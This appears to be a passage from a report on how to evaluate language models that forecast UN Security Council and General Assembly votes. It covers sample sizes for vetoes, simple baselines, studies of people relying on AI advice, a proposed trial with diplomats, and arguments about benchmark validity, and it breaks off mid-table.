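- Metaculus' *How many United Nations Security Council Resolutions concerning Syria will be vetoed* asked about Russian vetoes over four months of 2018. The median forecast was 0.136, and there were none.

In all three cases the expected non-event happened, so a model could have matched the crowd by always predicting that nothing would happen.

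Negotiators would often want a *conditional forecast*, such as whether China would abstain if the sponsors removed an authorisation of force. Alexander lists answering conditional questions among the abilities researchers still need to test. Conditional forecasts of Council votes are hard to score because the Council usually votes on only one version of a text.

### Twenty years of vetoes

The Security Council produces too few vetoes to test a model quickly. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate a model's detection rate, meaning its recall on rejected drafts. For a detection rate *p* and a margin of error *e*, the number of rejected drafts needed for a 95% interval is approximately:

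n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

In UNBench, GPT-4o correctly identified 35 of 53 rejected drafts, or 66%. Estimating a rate near 66% to within ten percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 86 rejected drafts. Nangia and colleagues report that UNSC-Bench has 24 vetoed drafts from 2020 to 2025, or four a year. At that rate, 86 would take more than 21 years to accumulate.

Collecting enough cases would take about 12 years at the 2024 rate of seven vetoed drafts a year, and 43 years at the 2025 rate of two. At least three drafts had been vetoed in 2026 by the end of October: the Hormuz draft in April, one on monitoring sanctions against Iran in September (Euronews, *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions*, 2026), and the American draft on Western Sahara. Drafts that fail for lack of votes would add a few more cases.

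A single year of forecasts would provide very little evidence of how well a model predicts vetoes. Even if the model correctly predicted all four vetoed drafts, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 40% to 100%.

Comparing two forecasters takes even longer. Suppose that only the model is right on 15% of rejected drafts, and only the other forecaster is right on 5%. The model's detection rate is then ten points higher, but a test would need about 155 rejected drafts, or 39 years, to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. The developer would have replaced the model many times by then. A long test could evaluate a fixed procedure, such as always using a company's newest model with the same prompt, but it would combine results from many different models.

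### Getting more evidence from each year

Probabilities contain more information than yes-or-no answers. When a draft fails, a forecast that gave it a 45% chance of failure is better than one that gave it 2%, although both would count as the same wrong answer if reduced to yes or no. But most of the evidence still comes from a few drafts. In a hypothetical year, the Council votes on 50 drafts and four fail. A simple baseline forecasts an 8% chance of failure for every draft.

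| Drafts | Model's forecast of failure | Rival's total squared error | Model's total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 rejected | 70% | 2.54 | 0.27 |
| 1 rejected | 5% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 2 adopted | 70% | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 44 adopted | 3% | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| All 50 | | 3.68 | 2.19 |

The average Brier score is 0.044 for the model and 0.074 for the rival. The 44 routine drafts account for only about a sixth of the difference. If every year looked like this one, a test would need about 380 drafts, or seven to eight years, for an 80% chance of showing that the model was better even than this very weak rival.

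Researchers shouldn't enlarge a test by adding unrelated questions with roughly even odds. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test that is half such questions and half events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but can only say 50% on the other questions gets a Brier score of 0.125. One with no special skill on rare events and moderate skill on the others gets a better score of about 0.10, even though the first would be far more useful for forecasting vetoes.

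Counting other failed negotiations would help more. By early August 2026, permanent members had vetoed only one draft that year, but disagreement had also stopped the mine-clearing draft and presidential statements on five subjects, according to Security Council Report. Such statements need the support of all fifteen members. Asking whether the Council would agree on each text by a set date would have produced seven failures instead of one. However, finding out about the texts in time is difficult. In its report on the veto, Security Council Report says that a written record exists only if a draft circulates as a Council document, which usually happens when its sponsors expect it to pass.

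The General Assembly offers many more votes. The 5,555 divided resolutions that Chupilkin collected average about 69 a year, with 151 state votes each, or more than 10,000 votes a year. But these votes aren't independent. A model that misreads the clause dividing the Assembly may get dozens of states wrong at once. If ρ is the correlation between its being right about one state and right about another on the same text, then *m* votes are worth only this many independent ones:

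effective votes = m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 151 votes and a correlation of 0.1, one text provides about as much information as nine independent votes, and a year's texts about as much as 650. At a correlation of 0.3, those figures fall to about three and 230. Both correlations are assumptions, which a researcher could replace with an estimate from the model's own errors. Zhang and Stadie resample their forecasting questions in clusters to get confidence intervals, and a voting test could do the same with whole texts.

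The outcomes of votes on different texts can also be linked. American efforts to cut back peace operations have affected several missions at once, so a forecaster who judged that policy correctly would get many mandate votes right. Paleka and colleagues describe how such links can reward overconfidence. In September 2024, many questions about 2025 depended on who would win the American presidential election. A model that treated one result as certain would do either extremely well or very badly, and among many such models the lucky ones would top the ranking. Testing over several separate periods makes it less likely that a model will stay at the top through luck.

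Votes in other institutions, such as the European Parliament or the UN Human Rights Council, would also enlarge the sample. They could show whether a model reads political texts well in general, but no member of either body has a veto, so these results should stay separate from the Security Council's unless the model is about equally accurate on both sets of votes.

### Simple rivals

A good score means more if the model beats forecasts that anyone could make. One such rule is that a state will repeat its last vote on the same subject. Here is how it would have done on the three vetoed drafts of 2026:

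| Draft | Earlier position | Does the rule predict a veto? |
|---|---|---|
| Hormuz shipping, April | Russia and China abstained in March when the Council condemned Iran's strikes | No |
| Iran sanctions, September | Both voted in March against holding a briefing on the sanctions | Yes |
| Western Sahara, October | Russia let a text backing Morocco's claim pass in 2025 | No |

Three cases are too few to establish how accurate the rule is, and the result depends on what counts as the same subject, which the researcher should define beforehand. But the rule's failures show where a model could improve on it. Lederer reports that the 2026 draft on Western Sahara went much further than the previous year's. It would have ended the peacekeeping mission and called autonomy under Morocco "the only feasible solution". Someone who compared the two texts would have had reason to expect stronger opposition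 from Russia, which has long favoured a referendum with independence as an option. A test should therefore report separately how often a model is right when a state departs from its previous vote.

A second rule gives each state the position of its bloc, such as the European Union. The position has to come from earlier votes or public statements, because the bloc's votes on the text itself aren't known in advance. This rule can be a strong baseline. In the European Parliament study by Kreutner and colleagues, a small network that assigned each political group one position did almost as well as the best language model.

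Where a prediction market exists, its price is another baseline for judging a model's forecasts. ForecastBench gives its entrants this price on market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026 significantly beat the price after a correction for the number of tests. Such a strict correction could hide a small real advantage, and Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Still, 442 of the forecasters with enough settled questions to test scored worse than the price, so copying it would have been at least as good as most of the entries.

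For a foreign ministry, the most relevant comparison is with a diplomat's forecast, but none of the UN voting studies described earlier includes one. Several diplomats who follow the subject could give probabilities when the model does, first using only the documents it was given and then using everything they know. The first comparison would test judgment, and the second would show whether the model adds anything to what the ministry already knows. Diplomats might agree to the second only if their forecasts stayed confidential.

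Sponsors also forecast the outcome themselves when they decide whether to put a draft to a vote. If they begin to hold drafts back because a model predicts a veto, the predictions they find most convincing will never be tested.

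## Studies of people who decide with a model's help

The forecasting tests described so far score a model's own answer. In a delegation, a diplomat would read that answer, compare it with what other missions had said, and decide. The diplomat may ignore good advice, follow bad advice or already know the answer, so the model's accuracy doesn't measure how accurate the diplomat would be when using it.

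### Where a model's advice can help or harm

The clearest numbers come from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors working in dermatology answer 16 questions each. The doctors first answered each question alone. They then saw an answer from a system called CORA, with passages it cited from sources such as guidelines and textbooks, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

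The table divides the 736 decisions by who was right at first. Some of the counts are calculated from the published ones.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 473 decisions, 467 still right at the end | 48 decisions, 31 still right at the end |
| Doctor wrong at first | 171 decisions, 110 corrected | 44 decisions, none corrected |

CORA was right in 644 decisions (87.5%), but in 473 of them the doctor already had the right answer. It could correct the doctor only in the other 171, and doctors rejected its answer in 61 of those. In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, and doctors gave up the right answer in 17 of them. CORA clearly helped the doctors, but they would have been right more often if they had always copied its answer.

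*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines *over-reliance* on a language model as relying on it beyond what its abilities warrant. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake. Chanda and colleagues measured the two separately. The doctors adopted CORA's advice in 64.3% of the cases where only CORA was right (the adoption rate), and kept their own answer in 64.6% of the cases where only they were right (the resistance rate). Ideally, both rates would be 100%.

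When a doctor judged that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer, the adoption rate was higher (76.9%, compared with 34.0% otherwise), but the resistance rate was lower (34.8%, compared with 92.0%). The resistance figures come from just 23 and 25 decisions, and the questions where a wrong answer had convincing citations may have been harder anyway. Still, a diplomat could similarly be persuaded by a wrong forecast if a model backed it with a real paragraph from an earlier resolution.

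On UN votes, the model might have even fewer chances to help, because most votes are in favour and a diplomat would usually predict them correctly without its advice.

### Comparing the person, the model and the two together

A full test needs to score the person alone, the model alone, and the person using the model. If the person scores higher with the model than alone, the model helps the person. If the person using the model also scores higher than the model alone, the person adds something to the model.

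Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured differences with *Hedges' g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

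The same team's 2024 review, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, found a similar pattern, with a gain of 0.64 and a loss of 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in that review, person-AI pairs beat the better of the two by 0.46 when the person was stronger, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. This shortfall matters more now that the best AI forecasting systems are about as accurate as expert forecasters. A diplomat who overrules such a system without extra information may make the forecast worse. But diplomats often have extra information, such as what a colleague said after a closed meeting.

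These averages are a rough guide to any single use, because results varied widely between experiments. The comparison with "the better of the two" is also slightly harsh on the pair, because the higher scorer in a small experiment may have been lucky. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Some people working with a model do better than either the person or the model alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly by itself, and people using it did better. Llama-3.1-8B got only 39% right, less than the average person, yet people using it did much better than people alone. The large gap between the two models became much smaller when people used them. Both models are old, but the result is a reason not to choose a model for a ministry by its benchmark score alone.

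### Advice on identifying aircraft

In national security research, *automation bias* means following automated advice too readily, and *algorithm aversion* means rejecting it too readily. Horowitz and Kahn studied both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was right.

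Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But switching is the right choice when the advice is right, so these rates don't measure over-reliance directly. The experiment dates from 2022 and didn't use a language model, so it is mainly of historical interest.

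Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the first survey in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the first survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. For the easier rounds alone, they report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. The two groups rejected correct advice at about the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the comparison group.

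The published rejection rates are probably misleading, because they seem to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start would then count as having rejected correct advice. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI, so about 524 rounds should have included AI advice. The published rates are based on 516 rounds, which is nearly all of them.

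A separate analysis of the rounds with wrong advice is easier to interpret. After adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task, it estimates that 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the public would follow the wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the gap, but they can't show this, because the cadets also knew more about AI and took the survey three years after the public did, when ChatGPT had become widely known. Participants had ten seconds to judge an aircraft, which is very different from preparing for a vote over several days.

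### Forecasters with an assistant

Forecasting is closer to what a delegation does before a vote. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a November 2023 experiment in which people were randomly assigned one of three chatbots and asked to forecast six quantities, such as the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea in December. Two of the chatbots ran on GPT-4 Turbo, one instructed to reason like a superforecaster and the other to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The third was a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

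Among the 991 people in the final sample, errors were 24% smaller with the good assistant than with the weak one, and 28% smaller with the deliberately bad one. The difference between the good and bad assistants was not significant. The bad assistant's own forecast of sea arrivals was 471% too high, so its users can't simply have copied it. One question about Bitcoin accounted for much of the bad assistant's surprisingly strong result. Without that question, errors were 41% smaller with the good assistant and 29% smaller with the bad one. Everyone had some chatbot, so the experiment didn't compare either group with people working alone.

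*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) did include people and models working separately. In this pilot study, 77 students and other adults in Berkeley, California, forecast live questions from the prediction market Polymarket, some about international relations. They worked in teams of three but gave individual forecasts. The table shows Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% would score 25.

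| Forecaster | Number | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| Models alone, average of four | 4 | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The 42 people who had a model scored about 13.6 on average, hardly better than people alone and far worse than the models. Ming argues that people's scores depended on how they used the model, and that curious and intellectually humble people used it best. But Ming sorted participants into the three styles afterwards, from notes on how they had worked, so the study can't show that teaching someone the third style would improve their forecasts. The two smallest groups also had only nine people each, and teammates influence one another. Ming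 plans a larger study that would assign participants to styles where possible.

Keeping the person's forecast separate from the model's may be safer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared giving people AI advice with a procedure that collects the person's and the AI's judgments separately and asks a second person to decide when the two differ. The separate procedure was more accurate in every dataset they examined, which they attribute to people's difficulty in telling good AI advice from bad. However, it needs a second person, whom a small mission may not have.

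### What humanitarian negotiators wanted

Humanitarian negotiators, who bargain with governments and armed groups for access to people in need, do work closer to diplomacy. Ma, Su and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 of them for an early study, *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation*. The negotiators wanted help analysing cases and finding ideas but worried about confidentiality and bias.

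In a second study, *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do*, Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 negotiators and watched 18 others prepare for a negotiation using an anonymised real case. Each of the 18 spent about 20 minutes with ChatGPT, then another 20 on a second case with a purpose-built tool. The tool summarised where the parties agreed and disagreed and listed possible compromises with the risks of each, but left the choice to the negotiator.

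The negotiators mostly preferred to be given options and their risks rather than a recommendation. One said that whether to prioritise or avoid something was "up to me to decide". More than half pasted the whole case file into ChatGPT and hoped for a complete answer. In a hostage case, ChatGPT gave too little priority to rescuing kidnapped aid workers.

These results cover only preferences, with no effect sizes, because nobody scored the plans. All participants used ChatGPT first, so practice may have favored the second tool. The study used a 2024 model, so some of the complaints, such as the difficulty of writing prompts, may matter less now.

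The negotiators were fairly relaxed about factual errors because they check information with colleagues and local contacts. They worried more about beginners. But the study didn't test whether their checks catch a model's mistakes, and experience only partly protected radiologists in a 2023 experiment described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. Their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms.

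### Summarising, drafting and recommending

Diplomats who "use AI" may be using it for very different tasks. They still choose the position themselves when a model summarises a speech, translates it or drafts a reply, but a model that recommends an abstention is helping to choose the position. Evidence that a model does the first kind of task well doesn't show that it can do the second.

Ma and colleagues mostly document use of the first kind. In 2024 more than a hundred negotiators, from organisations including the UN, the Red Cross and Médecins Sans Frontières, tried ChatGPT in a summer programme run by Frontline Associates, a network of negotiators. They used it to analyse the context of a case and bring information together. This was training, not an official deployment. In the interviews, some negotiators described using ChatGPT in their own work to summarise transcripts and years of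 meeting minutes. They regarded themselves as fully responsible for the result. One had at first worried about confidentiality but had become comfortable entering transcripts, though not security protocols or confidential documents. Another called their organisation's guidance "very vague".

Outsiders are likely to know least about the most important uses. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) point out that governments have strategic reasons to hide which models they use and for what, and that suppliers have commercial reasons to stay quiet. They write that many early uses in foreign policy appear to be administrative, while interest in planning and decision support is growing. They screened the titles and abstracts of almost 80,000 records of research published between 2018 and April 2026 and identified 12 papers that evaluate AI for foreign policy, some only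 through simplified stand-ins for the real work. They recommend testing small, well-defined parts of a diplomat's work and leaving people to combine them.

A drafting test may not measure what people who use the drafts need. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, had six models write the official justification for 15 Romanian legislative proposals. Another model then compared each text with the real one. The best three models scored above 4.6 out of 5 for overall closeness, but models invented plausible reasons when a proposal had an unusual political background. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the best three, sometimes cited false article numbers or dates. No legislator used the texts, so the study can't show whether one would have noticed these errors.

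The two kinds of task sometimes overlap, since a summary can influence a decision by leaving something out. For example, a summary of the Hormuz negotiations that left out France's earlier objections could mislead a diplomat about France's position.

### A trial with practising diplomats

A trial could directly measure how a model's help affects diplomats, at modest cost. For example, 36 diplomats from different missions could each prepare for eight votes, four with a model and four without. The organisers would choose 24 General Assembly drafts that seem likely to divide members and have not yet been voted on. One busy session should supply enough at the Assembly's usual rate of divided votes. A computer would assign the drafts at random so that six diplomats prepare each one with the model and six without it.

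Every participant gets the same public documents and 45 minutes per draft. They forecast how ten named states will vote, list the objections they expect, and propose one change to the text that would win more support. Each diplomat's own state is excluded from the ten, so nobody has to reveal instructions from their capital. The model also does the whole task alone, as the third condition in the comparison.

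In two of the four assisted preparations, the diplomat records a forecast before seeing the model's, as the doctors did. In the other two, the diplomat can use the model from the start, as in an office, because committing to an answer first may make people more resistant to advice. Diplomats working without the model can also revise their forecasts, so the trial doesn't attribute to the model any improvement that comes from revising alone.

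| Outcome | Measure | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Brier score on the ten states' votes | The official record |
| Reasons for the forecasts | Rating for accuracy and relevance | Two blinded experts |
| Missed objections | Share of the objections states later raised that the diplomat had not listed | Two blinded experts |
| Proposed change | Rating of whether it would win support without losing the draft's purpose | Two blinded experts |
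| Reliance | Adoption and resistance rates | Calculated from first and final forecasts |

*Blinded* experts don't know whether each answer came from a diplomat with a model, a diplomat without one, or the model alone. Former ambassadors could serve as the experts. Style may reveal a model's answers, so an editor should put all answers into the same short format, and the experts should guess the source of each one to test whether the blinding worked. For objections, the experts can use the statements that delegations make to explain their votes, though some delegations explain nothing or hide their real reasons.

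If each diplomat is compared with themselves, a study with 34 participants would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of half a standard deviation. Detecting a difference half that size with the same probability would take about 128 participants. These figures apply only to the drafts chosen for the study, and a second round the following year would show whether the result holds for other drafts.

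Over-reliance is harder to measure because it shows only when the model is wrong. The preparations with a recorded first answer would produce 720 forecasts of individual votes. If the diplomat was right and the model wrong in the same share of cases as in the medical study, about 47 of those forecasts would test whether diplomats keep a correct answer after seeing wrong advice, and several might come from the same misread draft. The organisers could add invented drafts with deliberately wrong advice, much as Horowitz and Kahn did with aircraft, and tell participants afterwards. They shouldn't plant errors in advice about real votes, because a diplomat might pass that advice on to a minister.

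Studies should also test the form of the advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that when the AI's judgment was wrong, raters who saw it with evidence and reasoning did significantly worse than unaided raters, but those who saw only the judgment did not. The negotiators in Ma and colleagues' study wanted options and risks instead of a verdict. A later round could randomly assign diplomats to see either a forecast with reasons or a list of possible objections without a forecast, then compare how many real objections each group missed.

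## What must hold for a score to support a claim about use

A trial with diplomats takes months, so a foreign ministry choosing a model will often have only benchmark scores. Basing the decision on those scores requires several assumptions, which people rarely write down. Psychologists and examiners faced this problem long before language models existed, because they use test answers to decide who is ready for a course or a job.

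### What a score measures

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they failed an exam. A psychologist who only wants to predict sweaty palms needs no further evidence, but one who believes the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. If ambition explained the correlation, scores should also vary with students' career aims, which the psychologist can check.

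A *construct* is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers have in mind. Saying that GPT-4o gave the right outcome for 96.8% of the drafts in UNBench's adoption test involves no construct. Liang and colleagues also describe UNBench as a test of how well models understand political dynamics, and that claim involves a construct, understanding. A model could also score well by remembering the results.

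*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises two threats to construct validity that the psychologist Samuel Messick described in 1995. A test may leave out part of the construct, the skill it is meant to measure, as UNBench's voting test does by including almost no vetoes. Scores may also depend on something other than the construct. Messick calls this *construct-irrelevant easiness* when it makes questions easier for someone who lacks the skill, and a remembered vote count is a clear example.

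Many benchmark papers offer no evidence that their scores measure what they are meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are rough, since reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them read the same paper. UNBench also reports no confidence intervals.

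Researchers can also compare tests. Two tests of the same ability should rank models similarly (*convergent validity*), and tests of different abilities shouldn't agree too closely (*discriminant validity*). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 AI benchmarks. Models that scored higher on a general academic exam also tended to score higher on UNSC-Bench, so UNSC-Bench may partly measure general ability. Running the same models on UNBench and UNSC-Bench would show whether the two tests rank them similarly.

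### The argument from a score to a decision

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposed treating any use of a test score as an argument. The *interpretive argument* sets out each step from the score to the conclusion, with the assumptions behind it. The *validity argument* is the case for believing those steps. Kane warns that the weak point is more often a doubtful assumption than an error in logic, and that unstated assumptions cause the most trouble.

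Writing out the argument helps researchers decide which evidence to collect. Otherwise they tend to gather whatever is easiest to get, and Kane points out that they can then make quick progress without knowing whether it leads where they need to go. For example, if the main doubt is whether a model has memorized old votes, adding thousands of them to a benchmark would make it larger without resolving that doubt.

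Kane (2013) argues in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* that more ambitious claims need more support, and that showing what a score means doesn't justify using it for a particular purpose. The interpretation can still be valid even if a proposed use is rejected. A benchmark could therefore measure vote prediction well and still be a poor guide to the quality of a model's advice.

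Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this approach to AI benchmarks and express it in a short formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

An inference from the measured scores of a set of models also depends on added assumptions. Researchers state the inference they want, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against each one, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

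Even inferring that a model would do equally well on more cases of the same kind requires assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three that together are sufficient: the test data are independent of the model, the cases are independent draws from one unchanging source, and there are enough of them. All three are hard to satisfy with UN votes, because results get into training data, votes on one conflict tend to go the same way, governments change their policies, and vetoes are rare. Weaker assumptions are sometimes enough, but they usually widen the margins of error.

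### Five claims about a model

The table applies this approach to UN votes. Each claim goes further than the one above it and needs at least one new premise.

| Claim | Added premise | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reproduces recorded votes | The answer key and the scoring are right | Checked labels, and a comparison with always giving the same answer | Always answering "in favour" does as well |
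| It predicts unseen votes | The model had no access to the results, and new votes resemble the tested ones | Forecasts saved before the vote | On new votes, it does no better than simple rules |
| It tracks the reasons behind votes | It gets votes right because it weighs what matters to each state | Tests with edited drafts, and comparisons with states' own explanations | Its forecast stays the same when a decisive clause changes |
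| Its advice improves a delegation's decisions | The advice adds something, and diplomats can tell when to follow it | A randomised trial | Diplomats decide no better with it than without it |
| A delegation can rely on it in a given workflow | Daily use resembles the trial, and someone catches the serious errors | Monitored use on the delegation's own work, repeated when the model changes | Serious errors affect decisions more often than the delegation can accept |

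Predicting votes is easy to confuse with tracking the reasons for them, because several explanations can fit the same record. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits the rule that emeralds are green. It also fits the rule that emeralds are green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Examining more emeralds before that date can't show which rule is right.

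Under one rule, Russia lets drafts on Western Sahara pass; under another, it does so unless the text makes autonomy under Morocco the only solution. Both rules fit the 2025 vote, when Russia let a text backing Morocco's claim pass, but only the second fits the veto of October 2026. Both would have scored full marks on a benchmark that ended in 2025.

There is no answer key for why a country voted as it did. Ambassadors explain their votes in speeches, but they may hide the real motive. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar difficulty with checking a personality test against a psychiatrist's opinion, which may be based on evidence no better than the test's. In such cases, researchers have to combine several imperfect kinds of evidence. For UN votes, these could include edited drafts, speeches and interviews with diplomats.

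### Why two good studies may not add up

A ministry might try to support the more ambitious claims by combining separate studies. Suppose one study finds that a model rarely makes wrong forecasts, and another finds that diplomats catch most of an assistant's errors. Together, these findings seem to suggest that diplomats using this model would be left with very few errors.

Reynolds explains that such reasoning can fail when the studies don't cover the same thing. In an invented legal example, a model answers 90% of exam-style questions correctly, and lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in drafts from a research application. Neither study measured how often relevant cases were missing, so a fifth of the finished memos could still leave out a decisive one.

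Studies that do cover the same thing can also fail to combine, if people catch some models' errors more easily than others'. The number of errors left is:

errors left = errors made × (1 − share caught)

The share caught has to be the share for that particular model. Suppose diplomats check 100 forecasts from each of two models and catch 28 of the 40 errors, or 70%:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
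| Wrong forecasts | 10 | 30 |
| Errors diplomats catch | 2 | 26 |
| Errors left | 8 | 4 |
| Errors left, if calculated with the average of 70% | 3 | 9 |

Model A has the better benchmark score but leaves twice as many errors uncaught, because its mistakes are more convincing. Using the average catch rate for both models makes A look three times as safe as B. Wrong answers with convincing citations seemed to mislead the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study.

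A ministry can avoid the problem by measuring the final result directly, with its own staff, documents and checks. Reynolds calls this *replacement*, because the local study takes the place of the benchmark instead of building on it. The ministry could then show that a workflow is reliable without showing that the model understands diplomacy. But the result would apply only to that workflow, so a mission with different staff would need its own study.

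### The uses proposed for UNBench

Liang and colleagues suggest, but don't test, two uses for diplomats and international organisations. Forecasts of whether the Council will adopt a draft could help them adjust their strategy, direct their effort and build coalitions. For example, if a climate resolution looked unlikely to pass, they could lobby earlier or revise it. Simulated votes could help them find allies and opponents, which Liang and colleagues think might be particularly useful to smaller nations and non-governmental organisations.

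Reynolds recommends describing a study and its intended use under the same five headings, to show where they differ. Here is the comparison for a small state that sponsors a draft:

| | UNBench's adoption test | The proposed use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | GPT-4o answering alone | A current model and the diplomat who uses it |
| Cases | Drafts that reached a vote | Drafts under negotiation, some of which will never reach a vote |
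| Conditions | The text put to a vote | An early text, plus whatever other missions have said |
| Outcome | Adopted or rejected | A better text, or less wasted effort |
| Period | Up to 2024 | The coming months |

All five differ. These differences don't prove that the use would fail, but each one needs evidence that UNBench doesn't provide.

Liang and colleagues compare results by sponsor, which comes closer to the question of small states. Their scores imply that GPT-4o caught 28 of 42 rejected drafts from outside the Western European and Others Group, a UN regional group, with 12 false warnings. It caught seven of 11 from within the group, with two false warnings. But the sponsors outside the group include Russia and China as well as small states, so separate results for drafts led by elected members would be more informative.

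Liang and colleagues' voting results by sponsor are harder to use. They report that GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 0.690 on non-Western drafts and 0.537 on Western ones, and suggest that the model may struggle to simulate reactions to Western texts. But its average recall on the Western drafts is 0.358, exactly two-thirds of 0.537. The Western drafts therefore probably drew no votes against, so the two balanced accuracies aren't comparable. The same problem may also affect GPT-4o's voting scores before and after its cutoff.

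### Predicting a defeat and preventing one

A sponsor who learns that a draft will probably fail still needs to know what to do about it. Kane describes the same gap in education, where a college uses an algebra test to decide which students should take a remedial course before calculus. The college is also assuming that the course teaches the missing skills and improves students' chances afterwards. The test doesn't show this, even if it predicts very accurately who would fail calculus.

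A correct forecast of a veto doesn't show that removing a clause would prevent the veto. The sponsor needs to compare the likely votes on two versions of the text, but the record usually contains votes only on the version the sponsors chose to put to a vote. Their choice of version can hide the effect of wording.

Suppose sponsors write 100 strongly worded drafts and 100 mild ones that are otherwise alike. They can identify most of the drafts that would fail and hold them back.

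| | Strong wording | Mild wording |
|---|---|---|
| Would pass | 40 | 90 |
| Would fail, so the sponsors hold them back | 55 | 5 |
| Fail in a vote | 5 | 5 |
| Pass rate among drafts put to a vote | 89% (40 of 45) | 95% (90 of 95) |

Milder wording raises the chance of passing by 50 percentage points, from 40% to 90%, but the difference in the record is only six points. A model trained on this record could predict votes accurately and still lead a sponsor to think that softening the text would hardly matter.

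General Assembly records provide somewhat better evidence of how wording affects votes. Many of the Assembly's resolutions return each year with small changes, and members sometimes vote separately on a single paragraph. Researchers could test whether a model predicts how states' votes differ between two versions, instead of how they vote on one. Sponsors still choose which changes to make, so selection affects this evidence too.

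Even a correct answer about wording wouldn't settle what to do. Kane points out that decisions based on test scores also rest on assumptions about the value of different outcomes. Bahrain might have won more support for its Hormuz draft by conceding more, but at some point the text would no longer have been worth adopting. That point depends on what Bahrain wanted, which voting records don't show.

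### What a warning is worth

The value of a forecast also depends on what mistakes cost. In UNBench's adoption test, GPT-4o caught 35 of the 53 rejected drafts, missed 18 and gave 14 false warnings. Suppose a sponsor responds to every warning with an extra round of talks, which costs C. Responding to a correct warning brings an average benefit V, allowing for the times when the talks don't help. The net gain is then:

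35V − 49C

This is positive if V is more than 1.4 times C. The sponsor could also skip the model and hold extra talks on all 989 drafts, for a net gain of 53V − 989C. That would be better than using the model only if V were more than about 52 times C. The model is useful when preventing a failure is worth between 1.4 and about 52 times as much as a round of talks.

A false warning might lead a sponsor to weaken or abandon a text that would have passed, which is a greater loss than a few meetings. If the loss from each false warning is ten times that from a round of talks, V has to be more than five times C before the model is worth using.

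These figures assume that the sponsor would have expected none of the failures. In practice, sponsors count votes and hear objections during negotiations, so many correct warnings would be about failures they already expected. The table assumes that sponsors respond only to warnings that are new to them and can't recognise the false ones.

| Failures the sponsor already expected | New correct warnings | False warnings | When the model is worth using |
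|---|---|---|---|
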